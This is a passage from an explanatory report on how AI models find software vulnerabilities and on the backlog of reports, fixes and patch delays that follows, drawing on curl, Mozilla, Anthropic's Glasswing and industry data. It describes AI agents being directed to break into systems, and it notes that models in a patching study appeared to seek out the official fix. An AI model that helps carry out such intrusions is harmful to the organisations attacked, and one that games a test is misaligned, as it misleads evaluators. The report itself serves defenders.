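Mozilla's ratings also measure danger only roughly. Mozilla usually rates a flaw as high based on how the program crashes, and assumes that a determined attacker might be able to exploit it. It doesn't try to build an exploit. Most such flaws are useful to an attacker only as part of an exploit chain. The share of flaws that could contribute to a practical attack might therefore have fallen sharply without changing the ratings.

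When rating a flaw, curl's maintainers consider whether it could affect real applications, and they rarely use their highest ratings. Between 2021 and 2026, they published only two high-severity vulnerabilities, the latest in October 2023. In May, Stenberg took comfort that almost nobody found terrible flaws any more. Four months later, Anthropic's scanner found a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a curl user's machine, though only under conditions the maintainers considered very difficult to meet in practice.

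It was the only high-severity flaw among the 81 that curl's maintainers confirmed in 2026, so serious flaws in curl do seem to be rare, but we can't tell from one case whether they are becoming rarer. The maintainers rated none of the scanner's 45 findings in November above low severity, which could be a sign that flaws are running out. But the November batch may have been mild partly because Anthropic had already reported the worst flaw in September.

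Evidence from a wider range of software points the other way. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports a Google analysis in which vulnerabilities discovered by AI were more likely than others to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the target from a distance. This may be because people direct AI models at the code where such flaws are most likely. The result doesn't establish that the remaining flaws are becoming more serious, but it is evidence against the idea that AI searches mostly find trivial ones.

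### Mozilla's claim that defenders can find them all

Mozilla responded to the April results by arguing that a program's defects are finite and that defenders are reaching the point where they can find all of them. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", as quoted in *Mozilla: Anthropic's Mythos found 271 zero-day vulnerabilities in Firefox 150*. Two weeks later, the engineers who ran the search were pleased with the trend but more cautious, writing that they "haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs in Firefox".

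The first half of the argument is true of any program at a given moment, but a finite number of flaws can still be 50,000. The second half requires that searches keep improving until few flaws are left, that programmers don't add flaws faster than searches remove them, and that defenders have models at least as good as the attackers'.

Curl's experience is the strongest evidence that repeated searching doesn't quickly run out of flaws. The program is small, its maintainers fix flaws promptly, and several companies have searched it with AI for more than a year. But the rate of confirmed vulnerabilities had not clearly slowed by November. In October Stenberg wrote that he saw no end to the reports and didn't expect them to slow for several months.

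His explanation for the flood of reports, however, supports Mozilla's view more than the numbers do. Applications can combine curl's many options and protocols in an almost unlimited number of ways. AI models try strange combinations that real applications are unlikely to use, and the people running the models report every small discrepancy as a vulnerability. An attacker gains nothing from a flaw that appears only in a combination no program uses. If most of the reports are of this kind, curl has a nearly endless supply of trivial vulnerabilities and perhaps a small number of dangerous ones.

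Flaws in the same program can thus be dense under a loose definition and sparse under a strict one. The strict definition is the relevant one for judging how much an attacker could exploit, but it has the least data. For example, finding one serious flaw in curl in a year could mean that one remains, or thirty.

Mozilla is also optimistic because a design change can remove many flaws without anyone finding them individually. Security researchers had reported several escapes from Firefox's sandbox that relied on altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla's engineers froze prototypes by default instead of fixing each escape separately. In the logs of the 2026 search, they saw the AI models try this kind of escape many times and fail. Counts of fixed vulnerabilities leave out the flaws that such a change makes useless, so they can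 understate progress.

Mozilla also plans to have AI models examine each incoming code change. In the earlier example, where programmers added 60 findable flaws a year, a check that caught 80% of them before release would reduce the number to 12. The yearly search would still find hundreds of old flaws at first, but the number found would eventually level off at 12 instead of 60. Curl already does something similar, and Stenberg says it helps but the project still merges bugs.

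Mozilla could test this claim by repeating April's search on the current code with the same version of Mythos Preview and the same harness, budget and counting rules, leaving out flaws in code written since April. Suppose the first search had found exactly the 271 flaws fixed in Firefox 150. If the second found 27, the code would originally have held about 300 flaws that the model could find, and nearly all of them would now be gone. If the second found 200, the original number would have been about 1,030, and more than half would remain after both searches. Figures for successive releases can't replace this test because they combine flaws found by several models and by outsiders, and they depend on how fast engineers can prepare fixes.

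Even a second search that found almost nothing would only show that Mythos Preview had reached its limit, so the maintainers would need to repeat the test with each stronger model.

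## From a reported flaw to a released fix

Once a flaw is found, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether it is already known, and write, test and release a fix. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others, and people still make nearly all the decisions.

### The steps after discovery

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl handled reports when only three or four arrived each week. One of the seven maintainers on the security team usually replied within an hour. Several of them then spent from a few hours to several days assessing the report, and usually concluded that it wasn't a security problem. For the few valid reports, they agreed on a severity rating with the reporter, wrote a first patch, and normally waited for the next release before publishing.

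AI has helped most with reproducing the fault. Reports from Anthropic's scanning service, OSS Scanner, come with a *reproducer*, a file or script that triggers the fault on the maintainer's machine. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling". He found Anthropic's reports as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He said an engineer can verify a report right away when it includes a working exploit.

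AI is less reliable at judging severity than at finding real flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (91%) as real but rated only 1,094 (62%) high or critical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports a larger gap among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A model can detect that a program crashes on a malformed settings file, but the severity depends on who can change that file, which the code may not show.

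Duplicate reports waste time even when they are accurate. Professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of OSS Scanner and judged only one invalid, but another 11 repeated known issues or other findings, according to Pogorelec. The problem was worse in practice. By early October, Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By 2 November, it counted only 3,225 after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

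Someone can do this sorting before contacting maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

Releasing the fixes takes time too. Curl published 24 vulnerabilities with its October release, up from the 22 pending shortly before. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (16 October 2026), that he had also prepared corrected versions of three older releases, which took 55 patches. The team had stopped working on new reports for a few days to get everything ready.

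### Anthropic's funnel

The largest public record of this process comes from Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic launched in April 2026 that uses Claude models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic publishes a dashboard for its work on open-source software. The company sends some candidate findings to one of six outside security firms, which try to reproduce the fault, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers. It sends others directly to maintainers, in some cases because they have asked for every candidate finding.

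On 2 November, Anthropic listed 37,966 candidate findings. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports. The firms had reviewed 1,862 of these reports, while the other 3,225 came directly from Anthropic and might include false alarms. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and released fixes for 629.

Fewer than a third of the vulnerabilities the firms confirmed had gone out as reviewed reports. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic says many were real bugs it had not yet had the capacity to report, so the delays begin well before a maintainer sees anything.

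The table compares these figures with those that Anthropic gave when it opened the dashboard in May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 | 1.6 times |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2 times |
| Fixed upstream | 97 | 629 | 6.5 times |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 | 3.0 times |

Fixes grew by a larger percentage than reports, but from such a low base that the number of unfixed reports still tripled. The totals rose by about 149 reports and 23 fixes a week. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if no new reports arrived. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are false or describe trivial faults, and Anthropic probably misses some fixes that maintainers release without a public notice.

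Most of the 37,966 candidates had never been reported to a maintainer, so dividing the 629 fixes by that total gives a misleading success rate of 1.7%.

Dividing the number of fixes by the 5,087 reports is better and gives 12.4%, but it counts a report sent on 1 November as unfixed when maintainers had only one day to fix the flaw. The best measure would follow one group of reports over time, which Anthropic hasn't published. If every fix had been for a flaw reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed about 39% of that group in more than five months. The true share is probably lower, since some of the fixes must have been for later reports.

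In May, Anthropic estimated that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. That estimate was too low because it left out bugs still waiting for a patch, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them by then. For the same reason, BUSBY's already disclosed flaws gave too low an estimate of how long flaws stay secret.

The firms' confirmation rate of 94.2% may not apply to the candidates they hadn't yet reviewed. They had reviewed only 17%, and Anthropic gave priority to the serious ones. The rate also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. In curl's November batch, 91% of the findings were real faults, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by the maintainers' standard.

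### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, with only 15 added since early September. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but both numbers are accurate. They come from Anthropic's ledger, a public list with one entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

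*Glasswing* (2026), from the German website KIberblick, notes that Anthropic counts 629 flaws with a released fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report, but marks only 217 of them as fixed in the ledger. Part of the gap may be a delay in updating the ledger, because Anthropic's disclosure rules normally require a wait of about 45 days after a patch before the details of a flaw are published.

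But that delay can't explain the whole gap. The dashboard already showed 421 fixes in early September, and those should have passed the 45-day mark by November. Slow record-keeping may account for some of the rest, since Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches. When Poireault reported on the dispute, Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment.

VulnCheck's own research suggests that 217 is too low. It found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish a CVE along with a fix. Some findings have more than one CVE, but too few such cases are known to explain the difference. The figure of 15 new fixes is even more misleading, because Anthropic's dashboard total rose by 208 over the same period.

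Neither total includes what companies fix in their own products. According to Anthropic, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month of Project Glasswing. Other companies patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Security, a separate product running the weaker Opus 4.7 model. Anthropic says they were fast mainly because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private disclosure. Outsiders can't check these figures against a public list, but the figures make the open-source total a poor guide to how many flaws AI has helped fix overall.

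VulnCheck also argues that only two of the 442 CVEs are known to have led to attacks. That is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them is meant to prevent attacks. VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger.

### How much maintainers can handle

Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner on 8 October because its AI was finding possible vulnerabilities faster than people could check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Projects that enrol receive the AI's reports without human review, first in one batch and then after each later scan. They can specify which inputs the scanner should treat as untrusted and how it should rate severity, and they can pause the reports.

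VulnCheck objects that this moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. But the service is voluntary, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says it is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Curl's maintainers asked to join. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reasons that other people with capable AI tools would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately.

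By then, the project was struggling. In October 2026, it received about ten reports a day for several days, roughly twenty times the rate of a year earlier. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026) that he had spent most of the week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them. Contributors were also proposing more AI-assisted code changes, some of which they didn't seem to understand, so the project limited each person to two open proposals.

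Curl's maintainers had already tried taking a break, accepting no vulnerability reports between 1 July and 3 August except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, explained that they needed rest after about four months of heavy pressure. He conceded that attackers probably wouldn't rest, and that the maintainers would read about any emergency in August. They also postponed the next release by two weeks to deal with the reports they expected on their return.

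On 26 October, curl began handling flaws of low and medium severity in public. Over 90% of recent submissions had fallen below high severity, so the change covered most of the work. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hoped outsiders would help assess reports and check fixes before release, but he didn't expect each report to need less work. The maintainers had considered rejecting all low-severity flaws, but people can appeal under the CVE system, and another organisation would then issue the identifier anyway.

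Radare2 shows how much one person can do with AI and some uninterrupted time. When the 372 reports arrived, pancake asked his employer, the security company NowSecure, for a couple of weeks to work on them. With the help of AI agents, he fixed about 200 in four days, though he did much of the reviewing and testing himself. He also had to prepare the advisories, which meant assessing each flaw's impact, finding the change that introduced it and checking whether the fix covered related cases. He wrote a separate program to manage the advisories.

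That pace may be hard to match elsewhere. Pancake knows the code well and maintains it mostly alone, so he rarely has to wait for a colleague's approval. A mistake in radare2 also affects far fewer people than one in curl. But his experience shows that a maintainer who has time to fix flaws can do it faster than Anthropic's totals suggest.

Money for AI won't necessarily provide that time. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and a new fund with $35 million in Claude credits. Maintainers can use the credits to draft and test fixes, but not to pay a volunteer to take two weeks off work. Some projects may also lose their existing experts. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, a cryptography library that curl supports, have announced that they will stop working on it in April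 2027. Stenberg mentions no reason, so the decision may be unrelated to AI reports. He doubts that a new team will appear by the spring.

### Whether AI can write the fixes

Maintainers could clear the backlog much faster if they could trust AI to write the fixes. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested AI-written fixes for six serious flaws in programs including Linux, Chrome and the Exim mail server.

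In the interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet explains that the researchers chose flaws less than two months old so that the fixes would not be in the models' training data. Each flaw needed changes in several parts of the code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts per flaw, repeating every combination of nine prompts and three set-ups 20 times. Some prompts contained correct guidance, while others were wrong about the cause or the fix. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked for the official patch.

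The first two rows of the table come from 1Password, and the breakdown of failures comes from TechRadar's *Shock horror*.

| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw cleanly | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw exploitable | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw exploitable and added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

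The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean. Correct guidance raised the share of clean patches to only 31%, while wrong guidance lowered it to 15%. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the known route to the dangerous code without making that code safe.

Each attempt cost between $2.11 and $2.81 in computing, and about one in four produced a clean fix, so a clean fix cost roughly $8 to $11 on average. But someone still has to tell the clean patch from the three others. Checking that a patch blocks every way to exploit the flaw and breaks nothing else can take longer than writing it.

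FLAWED probably understates what AI can do with better tools. The researchers chose difficult flaws, deliberately included bad guidance, and used default settings with cost limits. After publication, critics told them that these constraints might have held the models back. Results also varied widely between the six flaws, so a different six could easily have changed the average.

An easier test gave much better results. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), researchers at Georgia Tech asked AI agents to fix flaws that had been planted in 24 open-source projects for a competition and had caused 63 crashes. The agents received the input that caused each crash and had up to three attempts to fix it. After each failed attempt, they received automatic feedback on what had gone wrong. The best of ten combinations of model and software fixed about 45 of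 the 63 correctly (71%), compared with 33 (52%) for a 2025 system.

Depending on the system, 20 to 40% of the patches that compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the crash were still wrong. The researchers found the errors only by reading the patches themselves. Among 145 such patches, the most common problem was a change to the program's normal behaviour (55 cases), followed by a repair that treated the symptom instead of the cause (38). A model that compared several candidate patches could often pick a better one, but this didn't eliminate wrong patches.

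Pancake saw similar mistakes in the patches that came with his 372 reports. Many of them suppressed the symptom, ignored the reasons behind the program's design or left similar bugs nearby. Models have improved since both studies, and he used newer ones for his own fixes, but he still reviewed the work himself.

A bad fix can be worse than a delayed one, because the announcement shows attackers where to look and users who install the fix believe they are safe. If half of 100 rushed fixes left a flaw exploitable, the project's list of open problems would shrink by 100, but only 50 exploitable weaknesses would be gone, and attackers would have public clues to each of the other 50.

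### A backlog is worth stealing

Someone who stole a list of unfixed flaws would get the results of an expensive search without having to run it. The reports in curl's and radare2's batches described each problem and gave a way to reproduce it. A thief with such reports wouldn't need a model that could find the flaws, only enough skill to exploit some of them. A theft could therefore suddenly and sharply increase the exploitable slack for a weak attacker.

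SecurityPal (2026), a company blog, argues that a flaw somebody has found but not fixed isn't obviously safer than one nobody knows about, because knowledge of it can leak. Anthropic tries to limit this risk by including only a *hash* of the report, a string of characters computed from its contents, in the ledger until the flaw's disclosure window closes. Readers can't reconstruct the report from the hash, but they can later check that the published report matches it.

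The hash keeps the public ledger safe but doesn't protect the reports themselves. Anthropic, the outside firms and the maintainers all hold copies of some of them. If each of the 680 projects had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing its reports to a thief, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would lose them within a year would be about 49%. A theft from one project would expose only seven or eight reports on average, whereas a break-in at Anthropic could expose thousands.

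The list would be less valuable to an attacker with a similar model, who could find many of the same flaws himself. Some of the reports would also be false, and many of the real flaws would be too minor to exploit. The greatest danger would come from serious flaws that only the best models can find, because the theft would reveal them to attackers without such a model.

Deadlines limit how long a flaw can stay on a private list. Anthropic's usual policy is to publish after 90 days, but Pogorelec notes that unchecked OSS Scanner reports have no mandatory deadline. This spares maintainers some pressure, though a real flaw could remain unfixed and secret for years.

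Curl no longer keeps a secret list of minor flaws that attackers could steal, but attackers can read new reports as soon as everyone else. *Scrutinize our assessments* explains that the project adds a fix to its public code as soon as the fix works, but doesn't publish the flaw in the CVE database until the next release, which may be several weeks later. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, which is why curl still handles high-severity and critical ones in private.

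## Fixed flaws that stay open on running machines

A fix protects only the machines it is installed on. The image library's maintainer published his fix in April, but the hospital's computers didn't get it until September. For those five months the hospital was arguably worse off than before, because attackers could read about a flaw its computers still had.

### How a fix helps attackers

A fix shows roughly where the flaw was. An attacker who compares the old code with the new has a few altered lines to study instead of hundreds of thousands. He still has to work out how to use the flaw, but if he succeeds, his exploit may work on every machine that runs the old version. Rescorla had doubts about publishing flaws largely because of this risk to owners who are slow to install fixes.

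Maintainers try to give users a head start with an *embargo*, the agreed period of secrecy in coordinated disclosure. Before curl's October release, Stenberg withheld the details of the serious flaw reported in September. He planned to send the fix early to paying customers and to a mailing list for the people who package software for operating systems, so they could have their own updates ready.

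The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI is weakening embargoes in open-source projects. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), he thinks that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, and that projects need to prepare and release fixes faster. Projects that work in public can hardly avoid leaving such clues. For example, a vaguely described code change may be a security fix. Few people have time to check every change in every project, but AI agents could do it cheaply.

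A case from October 2026 shows how little time attackers need. Two critical flaws in PHP, which most websites use, leaked before their fix was ready. Decoy servers that Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded attempts to exploit the flaws 12 hours before the fix and four days before the official disclosure. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article published by a venture-capital firm, describes the case. It supports Madhavapeddy's argument only indirectly, because a leak reveals more than a vague code change does.

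Shorter embargoes also have a drawback. Many people get curl as part of an operating system, so if curl released a fix without warning anyone, they would have to wait for their supplier to prepare an update while attackers studied the change.

### How long owners take to install fixes

Most measurements of how long owners take to install fixes use a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. The catalogue had about 1,500 entries in February 2026. Attackers have already used these flaws, so owners have good reason to hurry, and CISA recommends fixing most of them within 21 days.

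The credit-rating agency Moody's reported in October that owners take a median of 87 days to install fixes. DIGIT's *Known Cyber Vulnerabilities Remain Exposed for 87 Days, Moody's Finds* (2026) traces the figure to March research first published in Moody's *AI is uncovering software bugs faster than firms can patch them* (2026). The data are from February, before most of the year's large AI searches for flaws, and Moody's acknowledged that installation times may have changed since.

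*Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (Moody's, 2026) covers about 9,500 organisations, using internet scans for vulnerable systems by Moody's affiliate Bitsight. It times each flaw from when a scan first detects it on an organisation's network until it disappears from view and stays away for 15 days. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes the 87 days as running from disclosure, but they run from first detection. Bitsight usually needs days or weeks after disclosure before it can detect a new flaw, so the delay since disclosure is even longer.

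Verizon's 2026 breach report measures the delay from inside organisations. It covers more than 13,000 of them in the year to October 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The security company Qualys supplied some of the data, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes that data in more detail.

| Measure | Clock stops when | Median |
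|---|---|---|
| Moody's, listed flaws used in ransomware attacks | The flaw is no longer visible from outside | 59 days |
| Moody's, all listed flaws | The flaw is no longer visible from outside | 87 days |
| Moody's, flaws not on CISA's list | The flaw is no longer visible from outside | 107 days |
| Verizon, listed flaws | The organisation has fully patched the flaw | 43 days |
| Qualys, listed flaws | One instance of the flaw is closed | 9 days |

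The Qualys and Verizon figures can both be right. Suppose a company finds a flaw on 100 computers, patches half of them within nine days and finishes the last on day 43. The median time per computer is nine days, but the time to patch all of them is 43. Moody's counts only systems visible from the internet, which may be harder to take offline for patching than an office laptop. Qualys's customers pay for a service that finds flaws, so they may be more diligent than average.

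Verizon's median of 43 days to fix a flaw, up from 32 a year earlier, is probably too optimistic. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38%. They partly fixed another 58% and left 16% alone, according to figures that Blizine (2026) repeats from the report. If about three-quarters of the flaws were not fully fixed, the median for all of them can hardly have been 43 days, so the figure must mainly describe the flaws that were. Anthropic's two-week estimate for patching serious bugs had the same problem.

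Qualys avoids this by following every instance of a flaw (one flaw on one machine) from the day CISA lists the flaw. After 28 days, 35% of instances were still open in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024, and owners seemed unlikely to close 9% soon.

Owners closed more instances than in any earlier year, but the number of instances had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi concludes that patching by people has reached its limit and that organisations need to automate it. Qualys sells such automation, and some of the growth may reflect more customers or better detection, but the patching load has kept rising in 2026. In the spring, The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reported a warning that AI would bring a surge of urgent updates. Poireault notes that by October, Microsoft had broken its own record for security updates in three monthly releases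 in a row.

The delay varies widely between industries. In an average month of 2025, more than 60% of educational institutions, telecommunications companies, media firms and makers of technology hardware had a flaw on CISA's list that had been visible for at least 45 days. Fewer than a third of banks, utilities and oil and gas companies did. The share was 85% among Japanese companies outside finance. The low figure for utilities doesn't cover control equipment on closed internal networks, which Bitsight can't see because it scans from outside. Bitsight also tracks only about 35% of the flaws on CISA's list.

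How often flaws get fixed also depends on the type of equipment. *Edge devices*, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, stand between an organisation's network and the internet, so attackers can reach them directly. According to ASIS International, Verizon's 2025 report found that organisations fully fixed about 54% of the edge-device flaws it studied, compared with 38% of all listed flaws that year. Organisations evidently gave these devices priority but still left almost half of the flaws at least partly open. In Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), software development tools have the largest share of unfixed machines, followed by software that runs virtual computers and tools for managing computers remotely. In nearly every category, more than half of the affected machines remained unfixed.

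### How soon attacks begin

The security company Flashpoint found that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploitation fell from 745 days in 2020 to 115 in 2024 and 44 in 2025. Moody's compares the 44 days with its own figure of 87 days for defenders to argue that attackers are faster. But the 44 days end at the first known attack on anyone, when most organisations that still have the flaw have not yet been attacked. The average also covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers eventually used.

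Part of the fall may come from the same bias that made BUSBY's disclosed flaws look short-lived. If Flashpoint groups flaws by year of disclosure, those from 2025 had at most a little over a year to be exploited before the company published its results in February 2026.

VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited flaws, which is two or three times as long as CISA's. Its researcher Patrick Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security that the median time to exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Garrity suspects that attackers are getting faster, though better detection could also explain the drop. But the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of disclosure fell over the same period, from 29% to 23%. For that 23%, even an owner who installed every fix on the day of disclosure could have been too late.

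The fastest cases can be worse than these averages. Suppose 10,000 machines have a flaw, its fix comes out on day 0, and attacks begin on day 2. If owners patch half of the remaining machines every 30 days, the share still open after *t* days is 0.5^(*t*/30). The first row of the table shows this case, the second doubles the speed of patching, and the third assumes that owners never patch 9% of the machines, about the size of Qualys's long tail.

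| Machines still open | Day 2 | Day 30 | Day 90 | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half patched every 30 days | 95.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.02% |
| Half patched every 15 days | 91% | 25% | 1.6% | Almost none |
| 9% never patched, half of the rest every 30 days | 96% | 55% | 20% | 9% |

When the attacks begin, about 9,550 of the 10,000 machines are open. Patching twice as fast would close only about 430 more by then, but 2,500 more by day 30. To protect half the machines before the attacks start, owners would have to patch that many within two days. Patching faster at realistic speeds therefore does little against the first wave, but it greatly shortens the time later attackers have to use the flaw.

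At the end of August 2026, one person directed a few hundred AI agents against a print-management program used by schools and offices, four days after two flaws in it became public. The agents used a cheap model that anyone can download, and they needed less than four hours to go from an empty workspace to the first break-in. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, counted 395 victims in 48 countries, about half of them schools, according to Ezra and Zhang. In the example, 91% of machines would still have been vulnerable on day four.

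The share of open machines also understates how many organisations are exposed. On day 90, when 12.5% of machines are open, an organisation with 20 machines has a 93% chance of having at least one open, if each machine's chance is independent. In practice the chances are less independent, because one team often patches all 20 together. Still, this effect helps explain why Moody's found long-standing listed flaws at 78% of the organisations with the most internet-facing systems and at 7.2% of those with the fewest.

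Typical patching speed is a poor guide to risk. Across industries, Moody's found no clear link between average patching speed and the number of breaches. But industries in which more organisations had an old listed flaw in February 2024 suffered more incidents over the next two years. Larger networks tend to have more old flaws and more incidents, so this doesn't prove the old flaws caused the breaches. More than a quarter of the organisations had a listed flaw that had been visible for over a year.

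### Machines that rarely or never get the fix

Web browsers are relatively easy to keep patched. Chrome and Firefox normally download updates in the background and apply them when the user restarts the program, so a fix can reach most users without effort on their part.

Industrial controllers are much harder to patch. Operators have to test an update thoroughly and then wait for planned maintenance, because installing it may interrupt a factory or another physical process. Moody's cites NIST for these obstacles and adds that older systems may have no update at all. Hospitals have similar problems with scanners and infusion pumps, because a failed update could disrupt treatment and often only the manufacturer can supply updates.

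A home router whose maker has ended support will never get another fix, and its owner may not realize this while the internet connection still works. Replacing the router is the only complete remedy. Garrity says that VulnCheck often sees attacks on such devices and on other embedded products that CISA's list leaves out. The Moody's, Verizon and Qualys figures for exploited flaws are based on that list, so they probably understate how many exploited flaws remain open.

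Other machines stay vulnerable because nobody knows who is responsible for the software. Stenberg describes a meeting with a huge American power infrastructure company. Its security scanner had found an outdated copy of libcurl, the library version of curl, in a Windows system folder. The copy had several publicly known vulnerabilities, and the company asked the curl project to update it.

Stenberg couldn't help, because only whoever had built this copy of libcurl could safely replace it. A version built differently might crash the application that relied on it. The file hadn't come with Windows, since Microsoft builds curl into a single program without a separate library file, but thousands of Windows applications use libcurl and many install their own copy. The company didn't know which application relied on this one, and Stenberg advised it to find out.

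The curl project had already released fixes, and the power company wanted to install them, but the file remained vulnerable. The company also couldn't check whether the application that used the file relied on the faulty features, because it didn't know which application that was. The scanner detected this file, but some applications build libcurl into their own program file, where a scanner is less likely to recognise it.

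### More flaws, but few more exploited ones

By the middle of 2026, the surge in published flaws had not caused a similar surge in exploitation, even though so many machines remain vulnerable after a fix is released. Garrity says the number of CVEs in the first half of the year was up by about 45%, while the number of exploited flaws was up by only 5 to 10%. The ratio of exploited flaws to new CVEs therefore fell by about a quarter.

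One reason is that many of the new CVEs are of little interest to attackers. Garrity estimates that WordPress add-ons accounted for 5,000 to 10,000 of them in 2026, and companies can avoid those flaws by not using the add-ons. He also suggests that the number of attackers is limited and that they return to products they know. If attackers' time is what limits the number of attacks, more flaws won't lead to many more attacks.

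The comparison may also come too early, because a flaw published in June that attackers first used 80 days later would not count as exploited until September. Garrity points out that flaws exploited in a given half-year were often not published in that half-year, but he found the same steady pattern when he grouped flaws by publication date.

VulnCheck found a sharp rise in exploited flaws in AI products, such as tools for building agents and connecting them to other software. Attackers used the flaws to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Many of these products are new, poorly secured and connected to a company's most important systems. Garrity considers the products a bigger risk to companies than AI models that find flaws.

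*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as of 22 September, there had been no rise in attacks comparable to the record number of fixes. But on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving software that directs AI agents to break into systems. Its makers had intended it for security testing, but attackers were combining it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

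The NCSC's and VulnCheck's findings are compatible. VulnCheck's figures end in June, and the NCSC's rise began in September. The two sources also measure different things. VulnCheck counts each exploited flaw once, however often attackers use it, so the August campaign, which had 395 victims, would add at most two flaws to its list.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. If attackers' lack of time had been protecting organisations with old flaws, AI agents may now be removing that protection. In 2025, the NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on unpatched systems.

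The NCSC gave no figures for the rise, so it can't be compared with VulnCheck's percentages. The NCSC's examples also include forgotten access keys and unprotected connections between programs, which no software update would fix. It thought good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also thought the attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that later tools might be stealthier.

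According to Verizon, exploited flaws were the way in for 31% of the breaches with a known entry route in the year to October 2025, up from 20% the year before. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that this period ended before the surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws. AI-discovered flaws are therefore unlikely to explain the increase, as attackers were already finding enough machines without the available fixes.

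## From one weakness to control of a system

Most flaws give an attacker only some of the access needed to control a system. Someone who breaks into an unpatched machine usually starts with few permissions, on a computer that holds little of value, and still has to get past several barriers to control anything important. Counting flaws therefore doesn't measure how many ways there are to take over a system.

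### Barriers after the first foothold

In the image-library example, the hospital went without the fix from April to September. Suppose an attacker who wanted control of the hospital's patient records used a malformed scan to run commands inside its viewing program.

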